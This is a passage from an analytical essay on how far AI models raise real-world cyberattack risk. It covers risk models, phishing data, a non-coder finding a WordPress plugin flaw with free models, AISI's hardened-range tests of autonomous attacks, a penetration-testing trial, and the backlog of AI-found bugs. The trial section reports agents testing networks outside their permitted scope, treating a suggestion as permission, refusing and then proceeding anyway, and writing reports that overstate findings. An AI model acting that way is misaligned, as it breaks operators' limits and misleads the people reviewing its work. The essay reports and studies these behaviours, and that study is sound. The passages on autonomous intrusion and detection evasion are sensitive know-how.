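These cases show that some criminals use AI, but not how common such attacks are or how much harm they add. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that testing models doesn't show this either. Both worked at Cisco, which sells network and security equipment. They point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a danger, estimates how often it will happen, and estimates the consequences. A benchmark identifies a danger and gives a partial estimate of its frequency, but it doesn't measure the consequences.

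How often criminals misuse a model depends partly on whether it works and partly on whether they adopt it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defences. The harm depends on who adopts it and what they want, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

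Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had been able to write such messages cheaply and fluently since late 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names.

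If losing free domain names reduced phishing that much, writing the messages was probably not what had limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the computer scientist Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages, because only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would have no use for a model that writes more convincing messages, so researchers who measured how convincing the messages were may have measured the wrong thing.

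Lukošiūtė and Swanda also see a warning in earlier research on adversarial examples, images with small changes that make an AI system misidentify them. The 2013 paper that introduced the idea has more than 18,000 citations, yet they found a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals had used the sophisticated version to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

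The general argument is right, and it explains why a score on a cyber range can't be converted directly into a number of victims. The phishing example is less helpful for judging agents, because writing an email is one small part of a phishing operation and making it easier leaves the rest unchanged. An agent that finds a weakness, exploits it and copies out the data takes over much more of the work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from AI as moderate for people who asked a chatbot technical questions, but they expected greater automation to lower the barrier further.

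The 2026 cases also meet several of the paper's conditions for adoption. Cairn required little expertise, and the Seoul suspect attacked far more targets after he started using AI. It is less clear whether using AI was profitable. The Seoul group allegedly demanded only about $7,000 on average from the 38 victims, and the police figures cover demands rather than payments.

### More easy targets than attackers

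Sanabria thinks that a shortage of attackers was protecting most organisations, and gives the 2016 breach of Uber as an example. Two criminals had obtained more than 100,000 working logins to private code repositories. They looked up which companies the logins belonged to, sorted the companies by the popularity of their websites and started near the top with Uber. They had time to use only one other set of logins before the police arrested them, which left more than 99.99% of the logins unused.

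So these criminals had access and motive but ran out of time. If other criminals were in the same position, a tool that does the work for them should lead to more attacks, even if it never finds a new kind of weakness. This answers part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection. Attackers still have to want and adopt the tool, but they don't need a new source of profit if they haven't used most of the existing one.

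The Uber case is a single example, and it probably exaggerates the opportunity. The criminals sorted the list by popularity, so the companies they never reached were probably worth less on average than the ones they chose. Many of the logins may have led to nothing anyone would pay for. Extortion also takes time after the break-in, although the extortionist Anthropic described had Claude do some of that work too.

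More recent evidence supports the idea that easy targets are plentiful. Park reports that after the bank attacks, South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 (23%) of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October. The industry is regulated, and criminals have always had a reason to attack it. The chairman of the country's Financial Services Commission admitted that its response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

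### Multiplying four numbers

Whether Sanabria or the sceptics are closer to the truth depends on several quantities that change at the same time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way of combining them. Swanda is among the co-authors. They model nine types of attack, and estimate the yearly harm from each type as

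harm = N × A × P × H,

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attacks each one makes in a year, P the chance that an attack succeeds, and H the harm from each success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $50,000 of harm. That is 1,000 attacks, 20 successes and $1 million of harm. The same calculation gives very different results if AI changes some of the factors:

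| Invented case | Attackers | Attacks each | Success rate | Harm per success | Yearly harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Twice the attackers, twice the success rate | 200 | 10 | 4% | $50,000 | $4 million |
| The same, but attackers choose smaller victims | 200 | 10 | 4% | $15,000 | $1.2 million |
| The original attackers, each 16 times as active | 100 | 160 | 2% | $50,000 | $16 million |

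The factors multiply, so two doublings produce a fourfold increase, and modest improvements in a model could together cause a large increase in harm. The objection could still be right, as in the third case, where newcomers mostly break into small organisations that can pay little. Successful attacks can then quadruple while total harm rises by only a fifth.

The last case uses the increase in activity from the Seoul investigation and needs no new attackers. It is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, since an attacker who breaks into 16 times as many companies may not have time to extort all of them. The factors also aren't independent, because adding many beginners would probably lower the average success rate.

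To get the four numbers, Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm from each type of attack without AI, using past incidents and other data on real attackers. They split the chance of success into the stages of the attack, then asked how each estimate would change if a model could solve tasks of a certain difficulty on two benchmarks. For one type of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the others, language models gave the estimates in place of the experts. The researchers then drew values at random from the resulting ranges many times to show how uncertain the total is.

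The AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The models gave no evidence that AI consistently helped low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse, so we can't tell from them whether AI narrows or widens the skill gap.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the harm than about the chance of success. This partly supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection, which concerns the first three, because benchmarks are most informative about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The model is more useful for showing which assumption two people disagree about.

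The harm from each successful attack is especially difficult to estimate. KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119 affected customers. But Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at South Korea's five largest banks fell 3% in the 11 days after 30 September, from 675.5 trillion to 655.4 trillion won. The attacks may not have caused the whole drop, since customers move money for many reasons, and a withdrawn deposit is a much smaller loss than a stolen one. Still, an estimate that counted only stolen records would leave out this kind of damage.

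### What the 2026 figures support

According to Tangermann, an IBM report from early 2026 found nearly 50% more active ransomware groups than a year before, and 44% more exploitation of software open to the internet. Sanabria would expect both to rise, but ransomware groups split up and change their names, so the number of groups is a poor guide to the number of people. IBM's Mark Hughes thought attackers were using AI to speed up existing methods rather than invent new ones.

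The number of known flaws grew even faster. By mid-November 2026, software companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the 2025 total. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws used in attacks stayed steady, which seems at first to support the view that greater capability does not necessarily mean greater risk. AI helped people find tens of thousands of additional flaws, and attackers ignored nearly all of them, as they had with earlier flaws.

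But a steady share of a much larger total means that attackers exploited more flaws. If 1.4% applies to both years, they used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those from 2025. If attackers' time had been strictly limited, as it was for the pair who hacked Uber, the share should have fallen by about half when the number of flaws doubled. It held steady, which suggests that attackers also became able to do more, because they used AI, because there were more of them, or both.

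This is weak evidence, because nobody can count a flaw as exploited until someone detects an attack, and attackers may not use a flaw recorded in November until the following year. The figure also counts a flaw that one criminal used once the same as one that attackers used to breach thousands of companies, so it doesn't measure the number of attacks or the harm in the four-factor model.

A more direct test came in October, with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the updates.

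By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. So critical flaws, millions of possible targets and capable models were not enough to cause an immediate wave of known break-ins. That favours Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view, at least over the first five days.

Defenders had also reacted unusually fast. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their websites. These precautions, rather than a lack of interest among attackers, may explain why there was no wave of attacks. Five days is also early for a new flaw. In Lipson's account, incidents peak only after somebody has automated the attack and novices have started using it. And attackers like those using Cairn had little need for a new flaw in PHP, because they were getting into badly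 protected websites for about $50 each.

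## Autumn 2026: a first-time bug hunter and a hardened network

On 30 October 2026, nine days after PHP's developers issued their emergency fixes, Greg Otto reported a serious flaw in software that runs on more than 40,000 websites. Otto writes for CyberScoop, a computer security news site, and had no coding experience. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found the flaw in six hours with two free language models. He got the idea from an OpenAI executive's talk about AI-generated bug reports overwhelming the people who maintain open-source software, and wondered whether finding flaws had become easy enough for him to do it too.

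The flaw was in WPIDE, a plugin, or add-on, for the website software WordPress that lets site administrators manage files and edit code. An attacker without an account could run their own code on a site by tricking a logged-in administrator's browser into sending a request. CyberScoop's summary of the article calls the flaw critical, but *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026), the technical report that accompanies the article, gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which is rated high, one level below critical. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026) gives an earlier flaw in the same plugin the same score and rating.

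### Who did what

Otto knew that a one-line request to find a flaw somewhere on the internet wouldn't work, so he began by asking where to look. He wanted to avoid abandoned software, where a flaw would matter to nobody, and Linux, which thousands of researchers had already examined. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested a middle ground, an active, trusted tool by competent developers that was complicated enough for a mistake to go unnoticed. The search narrowed to WordPress plugins, which account for over 90% of the vulnerabilities found in WordPress. Gemini then suggested plugins that handle files, and Otto chose one called WPIDE.

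Otto then followed the model's instructions to install the plugin, open its code and search for a particular label. He didn't know what the label meant, and treated the unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map". The search returned a lot of irrelevant code, which he assumed was normal. He also learned the concepts he needed from the model, such as how WordPress checks that a request came from the right page. Much like the chatbot users in the 2025 trials, he carried out by hand the steps that a model suggested.

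According to the technical report, he tested the flaw on a live copy of the plugin. His code ran on the server, and a second request 21 minutes later ran it again. The tests included a negative control, an attempt that should fail if the tester has understood the flaw correctly. Experienced researchers use these to avoid false conclusions, but someone who had learned the basic concepts that day probably wouldn't think of one. A model probably suggested it, and almost certainly wrote the test exploit. Otto credits another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with helping to produce the report.

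Patchstack, a company that handles reports of WordPress flaws, confirmed the flaw 24 hours after Otto submitted it and later reserved an official number for it. The plugin's developers fixed it on 8 November, nine days after the report. Otto waited another two weeks before publishing.

So several of the six activities still needed a person, but not one with much expertise. Otto gathered the information by hand and made the final decision about which target to test. He ran the tests, but Patchstack's check is the main reason to trust the result. A model helped write the report, and Otto decided whom to send it to. He didn't need to move further into a system, because he was looking for a flaw rather than attacking a company.

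An honest beginner depends on experts like those at Patchstack to check whether a finding is real, whereas an attacker could try the exploit on a real website. The talk that gave Otto the idea was about how many bad reports such experts already receive.

### One success

The case shows that a person who can't code can use free models to find a real flaw in widely used software, but not how often this works. Even if Otto had been picked at random, one success in one attempt would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. He chose to try it himself, and a reporter who finds nothing in six hours has much less to write about, so readers will mostly hear about the successes.

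Otto also knew more than most beginners. His lack of coding experience puts him below the lowest level on AISI's scale, but he writes about security for a living. When Gemini suggested file-handling plugins, he could tell the idea was sensible because he knew of large breaches that had started with similar software. A complete novice would have had to take the suggestion on trust.

The plugin's history may have helped too. An earlier flaw of the same type had been public since July, and Otto found the part that the developers' fix had missed. Finding such gaps was once fairly skilled work. But a researcher can learn from a public notice what kind of mistake the developers make, and such descriptions had greatly helped Fang and colleagues' agent in 2024. If either of Otto's models came across the July notice, in training or in a web search, it had a good clue about where to look.

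RAND's novices had two hours more than Otto, and almost none of them finished the harder attack chains. His models were newer, but his task was also easier, because he could choose any plugin and needed only one flaw in it. RAND's participants had to get through the targets they were given.

To break into all 40,000 websites through this flaw, an attacker would have to trick an administrator at each one. In mid-November, OffSeq listed the July flaw as not known to be exploited and estimated a 0.2% chance that attackers would use it in the next 30 days. Otto doubts that his discovery will have anything like the impact of the PHP flaws.

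He nevertheless concludes that the barrier to discovery has disappeared for many types of flaw, and that thousands of people are learning that they can do the same. Some evidence suggests that AI is now normal in this work. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers a programme that pays for reports of WordPress flaws. The share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the following April. But many of those submitters may have been experienced researchers working faster. The number of first-time hunters who try, and the share who succeed, would be much better evidence about the barrier.

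### Real products, no planted flaws

An agent can do the steps that Otto did by hand. Irregular, the security company that helped AISI study token budgets, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a goal that the evaluators can check, such as gaining a certain kind of access, but no planted flaw and no set route. Some require a zero-day, and others require a known flaw in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July:

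| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In total, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difficulty levels are predictions, and they don't seem to match how hard the challenges are for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. A beginner therefore couldn't rely on an expert's judgment of difficulty when choosing tasks for the model.

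GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One let an attacker with network access run commands on servers that used a popular open-source database, including its latest version. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had turned off part of the browser's protection for this test, as Anthropic had when it tested Mythos Preview on Firefox, so a complete attack would have required a second flaw to get past that protection. The model also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them.

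These are much more valuable targets than a WordPress plugin, and the model worked on them without Otto's kind of step-by-step help. People still had to choose which product to attack, decide what would count as success, and handle the reporting. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the affected companies and developers. Because the goals were checkable, the results were easier to verify than they would be for a beginner who asks a model to find "something serious" and gets back a confidently worded description of a flaw.

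GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which makes Astra's results on AISI's hardened network more surprising.

### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI expected the range to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

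The institute published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long a human attacker would need. It also reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

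Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% or higher, well above Mythos Preview's rate on a much easier range in April. This reliability matters a lot to beginners, who may not be able to tell whether a run needs more time or has already failed. The cost wouldn't stop many people either, since $168 is only about three times what Cairn's users paid for each badly protected target they hacked.

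The two Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, formed ideas about where it might be weak, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Earlier agents had often needed a skilled person to notice that they were stuck. Zero Energy as a whole had no known exploit to look up, so the Astra models had to make that judgement themselves.

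AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. A model qualifies for that rating if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second condition. A model that meets this condition would suit an unskilled attacker, who would need to supply only the goal.

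Irregular's results give less support for the first condition, since GPT-6 Astra solved no elite challenge. The same model could still break into Zero Energy every time. I think this is because the two tests allow different amounts of choice, though neither organisation reports this as a finding. A FrontierCyber challenge sets one objective for one product, while a network has many machines and accounts, and the attacker needs only one combination of weaknesses to reach the goal.

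### From the test range to a novice with the public model

A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or accounts, but AISI considers that they effectively started inside an already compromised network. A novice would first have to break in from outside. A deceptive email may be enough to do that at some companies, but breaking in could be the hardest part at a company as careful as the fictional one. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version of the range.

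From there, the models carried out five of the six activities without help. They gathered information, chose weaknesses, built what they needed to exploit them, moved through the network and tested their own ideas. AISI staff set the goal and the test environment, and decided whether a run had succeeded. Nobody asked the models to write a report that a client could use. A professional tester who ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a real network would still have to explain to the network's owner what to fix first.

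Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team was watching the network for intruders or responding to them. According to Thesis9, the test therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, which would give defenders plenty of time to notice a model running experiments on their network.

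Irregular found a similar weakness in evading detection when it tested GPT-6 Astra on shorter, more narrowly defined tasks. The model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored only 52% in evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%. An experienced intruder could make up for this by telling the model to slow down or avoid a step likely to be detected, but a novice probably wouldn't know which steps those were.

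The NCSC, which in March had described attacks by AI models as noisy and fairly easy to detect, responded to the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This advice is reasonable even if the attacks are still noisy, because many small organisations, like Zero Energy, have some automatic protection but nobody watching. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

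AISI turned the safeguards off for its tests, which is the condition that matters most for a novice. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the public release, and says the results don't reflect how the model behaves in public use. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter restrictions on high-risk security help. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

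These are the developer's figures, and at 8.5% some answers still get through. But attacking a network takes more than one such answer. A beginner would need the model to keep helping for many hours while OpenAI monitored the whole conversation. Most beginners would not qualify for the more permissive version that OpenAI offers to approved users.

They could turn to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, but it didn't complete AISI's hardest range. In early December 2026, a novice could download a model that would attempt almost anything, or pay for one that could break into a hardened network but would usually refuse. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, one of them could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

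## November 2026: what skilled people still contribute

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, in every run without a person directing it, which raises the question of what a trained tester still adds. Yu and colleagues studied this by having 40 people attack the same simulated network, half of them with a language model, and then letting the model attack it alone.

All 40 participants had done penetration tests before. The researchers used résumés and project records to sort them into four levels of experience, and 26 fell into the top two. They then paired people with similar backgrounds and chose at random which member of each pair would get the AI. In Hack The Box's comparison, teams had decided for themselves whether to use AI.

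Each participant had eight hours, one starting address and a list of systems they were allowed to test. The network had an outer zone that anyone could reach and three internal networks behind a firewall. There was no flag to find, so participants had to decide what to attack and when they had enough evidence to report a flaw. Those with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the open-weight model that CrowdStrike later linked to the South Korean bank attacks.

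Reviewers checked every reported result against recordings of the work. A result earned 8 points for complete control of a machine or its main function, 5 for substantial access, and 3, 2 or 1 for lesser results. Two experts separately rated the 128 distinct findings and agreed on 115.

| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
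| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Findings, on average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about four times in 10,000. This evidence is far clearer than any from the 2025 trials, but those mostly tested chatbots and included beginners, while this trial gave an agent to people who already knew the job.

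AI mostly helped participants get past the outer zone. All 40 gained some access there, but 65% of those with AI went on to reach the internal network, compared with 15% of those without. People who got inside found flaws on about eight machines on average, with or without AI. AI may still have helped at that stage, because the three who got there unaided were probably among the strongest testers in the study, and a more ordinary group matched them.

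The highest scorer worked without AI, and the unaided group found 16 issues that nobody with AI found, 11 of them rated high or critical. Two unaided testers got inside through a network gateway, a route that never worked for anyone with AI. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 went through the same web application. A company that hires several testers who use the same model may therefore get largely the same test from each.

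### Steering the agent

The agent working alone scored higher than the average person in either group but never reached the internal network. It spent its time on one application in the outer zone and produced many valid findings that didn't get it any further. One participant's agent started on the same application and stalled. The participant told it to go back to a different application, and the agent then got into the internal network.

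Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options. The participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. A third participant got the same kind of report, accepted it and stopped. The model's technical ability was the same in all these cases, so the difference came from a person's judgment about whether the agent had really run out of options.

Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 interventions by human testers. In nearly half, the tester told the model what to do next, and in about a fifth, the tester restricted or stopped what it was doing. Testers corrected an error in only 40, so they were acting more like managers than technical reviewers. They stepped in most often while the model was trying to move further into the network.

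Participants who intervened more often tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). Of two participants who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. The correlation doesn't show that intervening caused the higher scores, because an agent that is making progress gives its user more to respond to. Another participant scored 126 with only 27 interventions but used about three times as many tokens, so more computing may partly make up for less human attention.

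Yu and colleagues take the agent's failure as a sign that getting deep into this network was still difficult without a person. They report only one run, though, and seven of the 20 people with AI didn't get inside either. An agent with the same 65% success rate as that group would fail a single run 35% of the time.

How much skilled people contribute also depends on the model. The researchers chose DeepSeek V4.1-Flash because it did well on CyberGym and rarely refused authorised work. The extra computing cost only about 5% of what they paid participants, or roughly $7.50 a person. The two Astra models formed and tested their own ideas about where Zero Energy was weak, which is much of what the best testers did for DeepSeek. Steering may therefore already be less valuable to anyone with access to a stronger model. Zero Energy can't settle this, because its agents effectively started inside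 the network, and getting inside was the step at which DeepSeek failed. Nobody has published a repeat of the DeepSeek experiment with Astra.

The study shows that AI can make trained testers much more productive, but not whether less experienced testers gained more. The appendices list how many participants were at each level of experience but don't break down the gains by level. Even a breakdown would reveal little about novices, because only two participants were at the lowest level, one in each group, and that level still required practical project work.

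### Out of bounds

A tester who goes outside the agreed scope may disrupt another company's business or break the law. Three-quarters of the people with AI tested something they had no permission to test, compared with a tenth of those without AI.

Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions in the AI group, so the total exaggerates how badly a typical user behaved. But even excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 people with AI went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 people without it.

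Opportunity could be part of the explanation, since people who get further into a network come across more systems they aren't supposed to touch. But it can't be all of it, because 15 people with AI went out of bounds although only 13 got inside, and the agent working alone went out of bounds 73 times without getting inside.

The recordings show several ways in which models came to test unauthorised networks. One participant asked the model to check two permitted networks, and it found a third and tested that as well without being told to. In another case the model listed a forbidden network among possible next steps, and when the participant picked it, the model treated the choice as permission. It carried on even after identifying the network as outside the original scope. A third participant's model refused to test unauthorised networks and then did so later in the same run.

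In each case the limits existed only as text that the model had to retain and apply over many hours. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing them in software instead, for example by blocking connections to any address that isn't on the permitted list. That should work for a fixed list of addresses, but limits such as avoiding anything that might interrupt a hospital's admissions system are harder to express as a rule, and somebody still has to know that they matter.

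### What testers hand over and what they check

The researchers also surveyed 167 people with testing experience, a median of three years. All but eight had used language models for testing in the past year, and most mainly used agents rather than chatbots. They handed over a great deal, but fewer than half thought the model could manage without them:

| Activity | Use AI in at least 26% of cases | Think AI can do it alone or with limited checking |
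| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a weakness | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Moving further inside | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying the result | 79.5% | 36.8% |

About 90% also used AI that often to build exploits. Three-quarters of users said they substantially checked a model's output before acting on it, and 87% said they still had to step in at some point, usually at key decisions.

Users' complaints depended on how much they delegated to the model. Among those who used it only for help with individual steps, the most common problem was that it misunderstood the target or went in the wrong direction. Among the 60 who gave it a goal and let it work out the steps, 43% listed the model exceeding the scope or safety limits as one of their two most frequent problems, more than listed any other problem.

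The survey also found that 85% of respondents would keep a person involved even if AI could carry out an entire test. Of those, 65.5% cited control of risk and safety limits as a reason and 53.5% cited checking the results, while fewer mentioned attack decisions and complicated environments. One tester had deliberately slowed down full automation because they considered it too dangerous on long tasks where the client's business had to keep running.

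Testers have an interest in believing that their work needs people, and nearly all the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. A bigger problem is that their main reason fits poorly with the experiment. Every participant with AI was there to supervise it, yet 15 of the 20 still went outside the permitted limits. Keeping a person involved provides someone to hold responsible, but in the experiment it provided little control.

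The case for having skilled people check results is stronger. Every participant who had AI also used it to write their reports, and reviewers rejected 25.5% of the 411 findings in those reports. One report described a suspected weakness as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another named the wrong machine. Some left out real results from earlier in the day until the participant asked about them.

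Unaided people claimed 139 findings, and the published averages imply that reviewers rejected about 27 of them, or roughly 19%. AI therefore made the reports only somewhat less reliable, but it tripled the number of claims reviewers had to examine and raised the number they rejected to about 105.

### The argument from fuzzers

Companies that write software face the same problem on a much larger scale, because somebody has to check and fix the flaws that models find. Carlini and colleagues argued in April that defenders would still have the advantage in the long run, based on the history of fuzzers, crash-testing tools like those behind Google's OSS-Fuzz. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but developers now run them routinely and fix many of the flaws before anyone can exploit them.

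Whether language models help attackers or defenders more depends on who can act on a discovery first. Developers can run a model on new code before releasing it, and no attacker can exploit a flaw fixed at that stage. Carlini and colleagues expect the advantage to go to whichever side gets the most out of the tools, and concede that this could be attackers in the short term.

Fuzzers offered little to novices because they only produce crashes, and turning a crash into a working attack used to take an expert. Mythos Preview could do both. But language models can also write fixes, which fuzzers can't. The history of fuzzers therefore doesn't show how language models will affect security, and it is more useful to look at whether fixes are keeping up.

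### Glasswing's ledger

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models have found in open-source software, along with a ledger of individual findings. On 2 November the totals were:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
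| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The numbers fall most sharply at the two stages where people have to do the work. Outside firms had reviewed 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed 12% of those reported to them. The stages aren't strictly sequential, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic says human review is the rate-limiting step, and that many confirmed flaws haven't been reported because nobody has had time.

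VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher, counting only 217 fixed flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, explains the gap. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Between early September and early November, VulnCheck's count rose by only 15, while Anthropic's rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity gave in September.

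Even the broader count is low. At 208 fixes every two months, the roughly 4,460 open reports would take about three and a half years to clear, and new ones keep arriving. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent. The ledger listed about 2,300 reports in early September and 5,083 in November, so many maintainers may have had only a few weeks to respond. They will also decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing.

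The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which mostly shows how much sorting the models' output requires. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. The increase therefore doesn't support another of VulnCheck's conclusions, that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Delay does have some drawbacks, since Garrity had found 18 flaws in September that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

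### Who does the checking

In October, Anthropic offered open-source maintainers a free scanner that searches their projects with the company's strongest models. Projects that enrol bypass Anthropic's review queue and get their reports immediately, with no human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had by then reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The service's information page, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

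This gets information to maintainers sooner but leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the 34 he had looked into by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low severity. The other nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck.

Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 25 reports they had decided on, while Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic's includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms check whether a bug exists, while maintainers also judge whether an attacker could reach it and whether the program was supposed to protect against that. Those judgments take years of familiarity with the project. One project's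 experience may not be typical, but curl had a similar one in May, when maintainers spent hours checking five findings that Mythos Preview had labeled confirmed and were left with one minor flaw.

Maintainers seem to fix more of the reported flaws when findings are checked more carefully beforehand. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small AI search for flaws. A person checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. The publisher has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It is advertising its own service, and nobody knows whether the flaws it found were easier to fix. But it says careful checking limits how many flaws it can report, which matches what Anthropic says about its own queue.

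### Microsoft's October fixes

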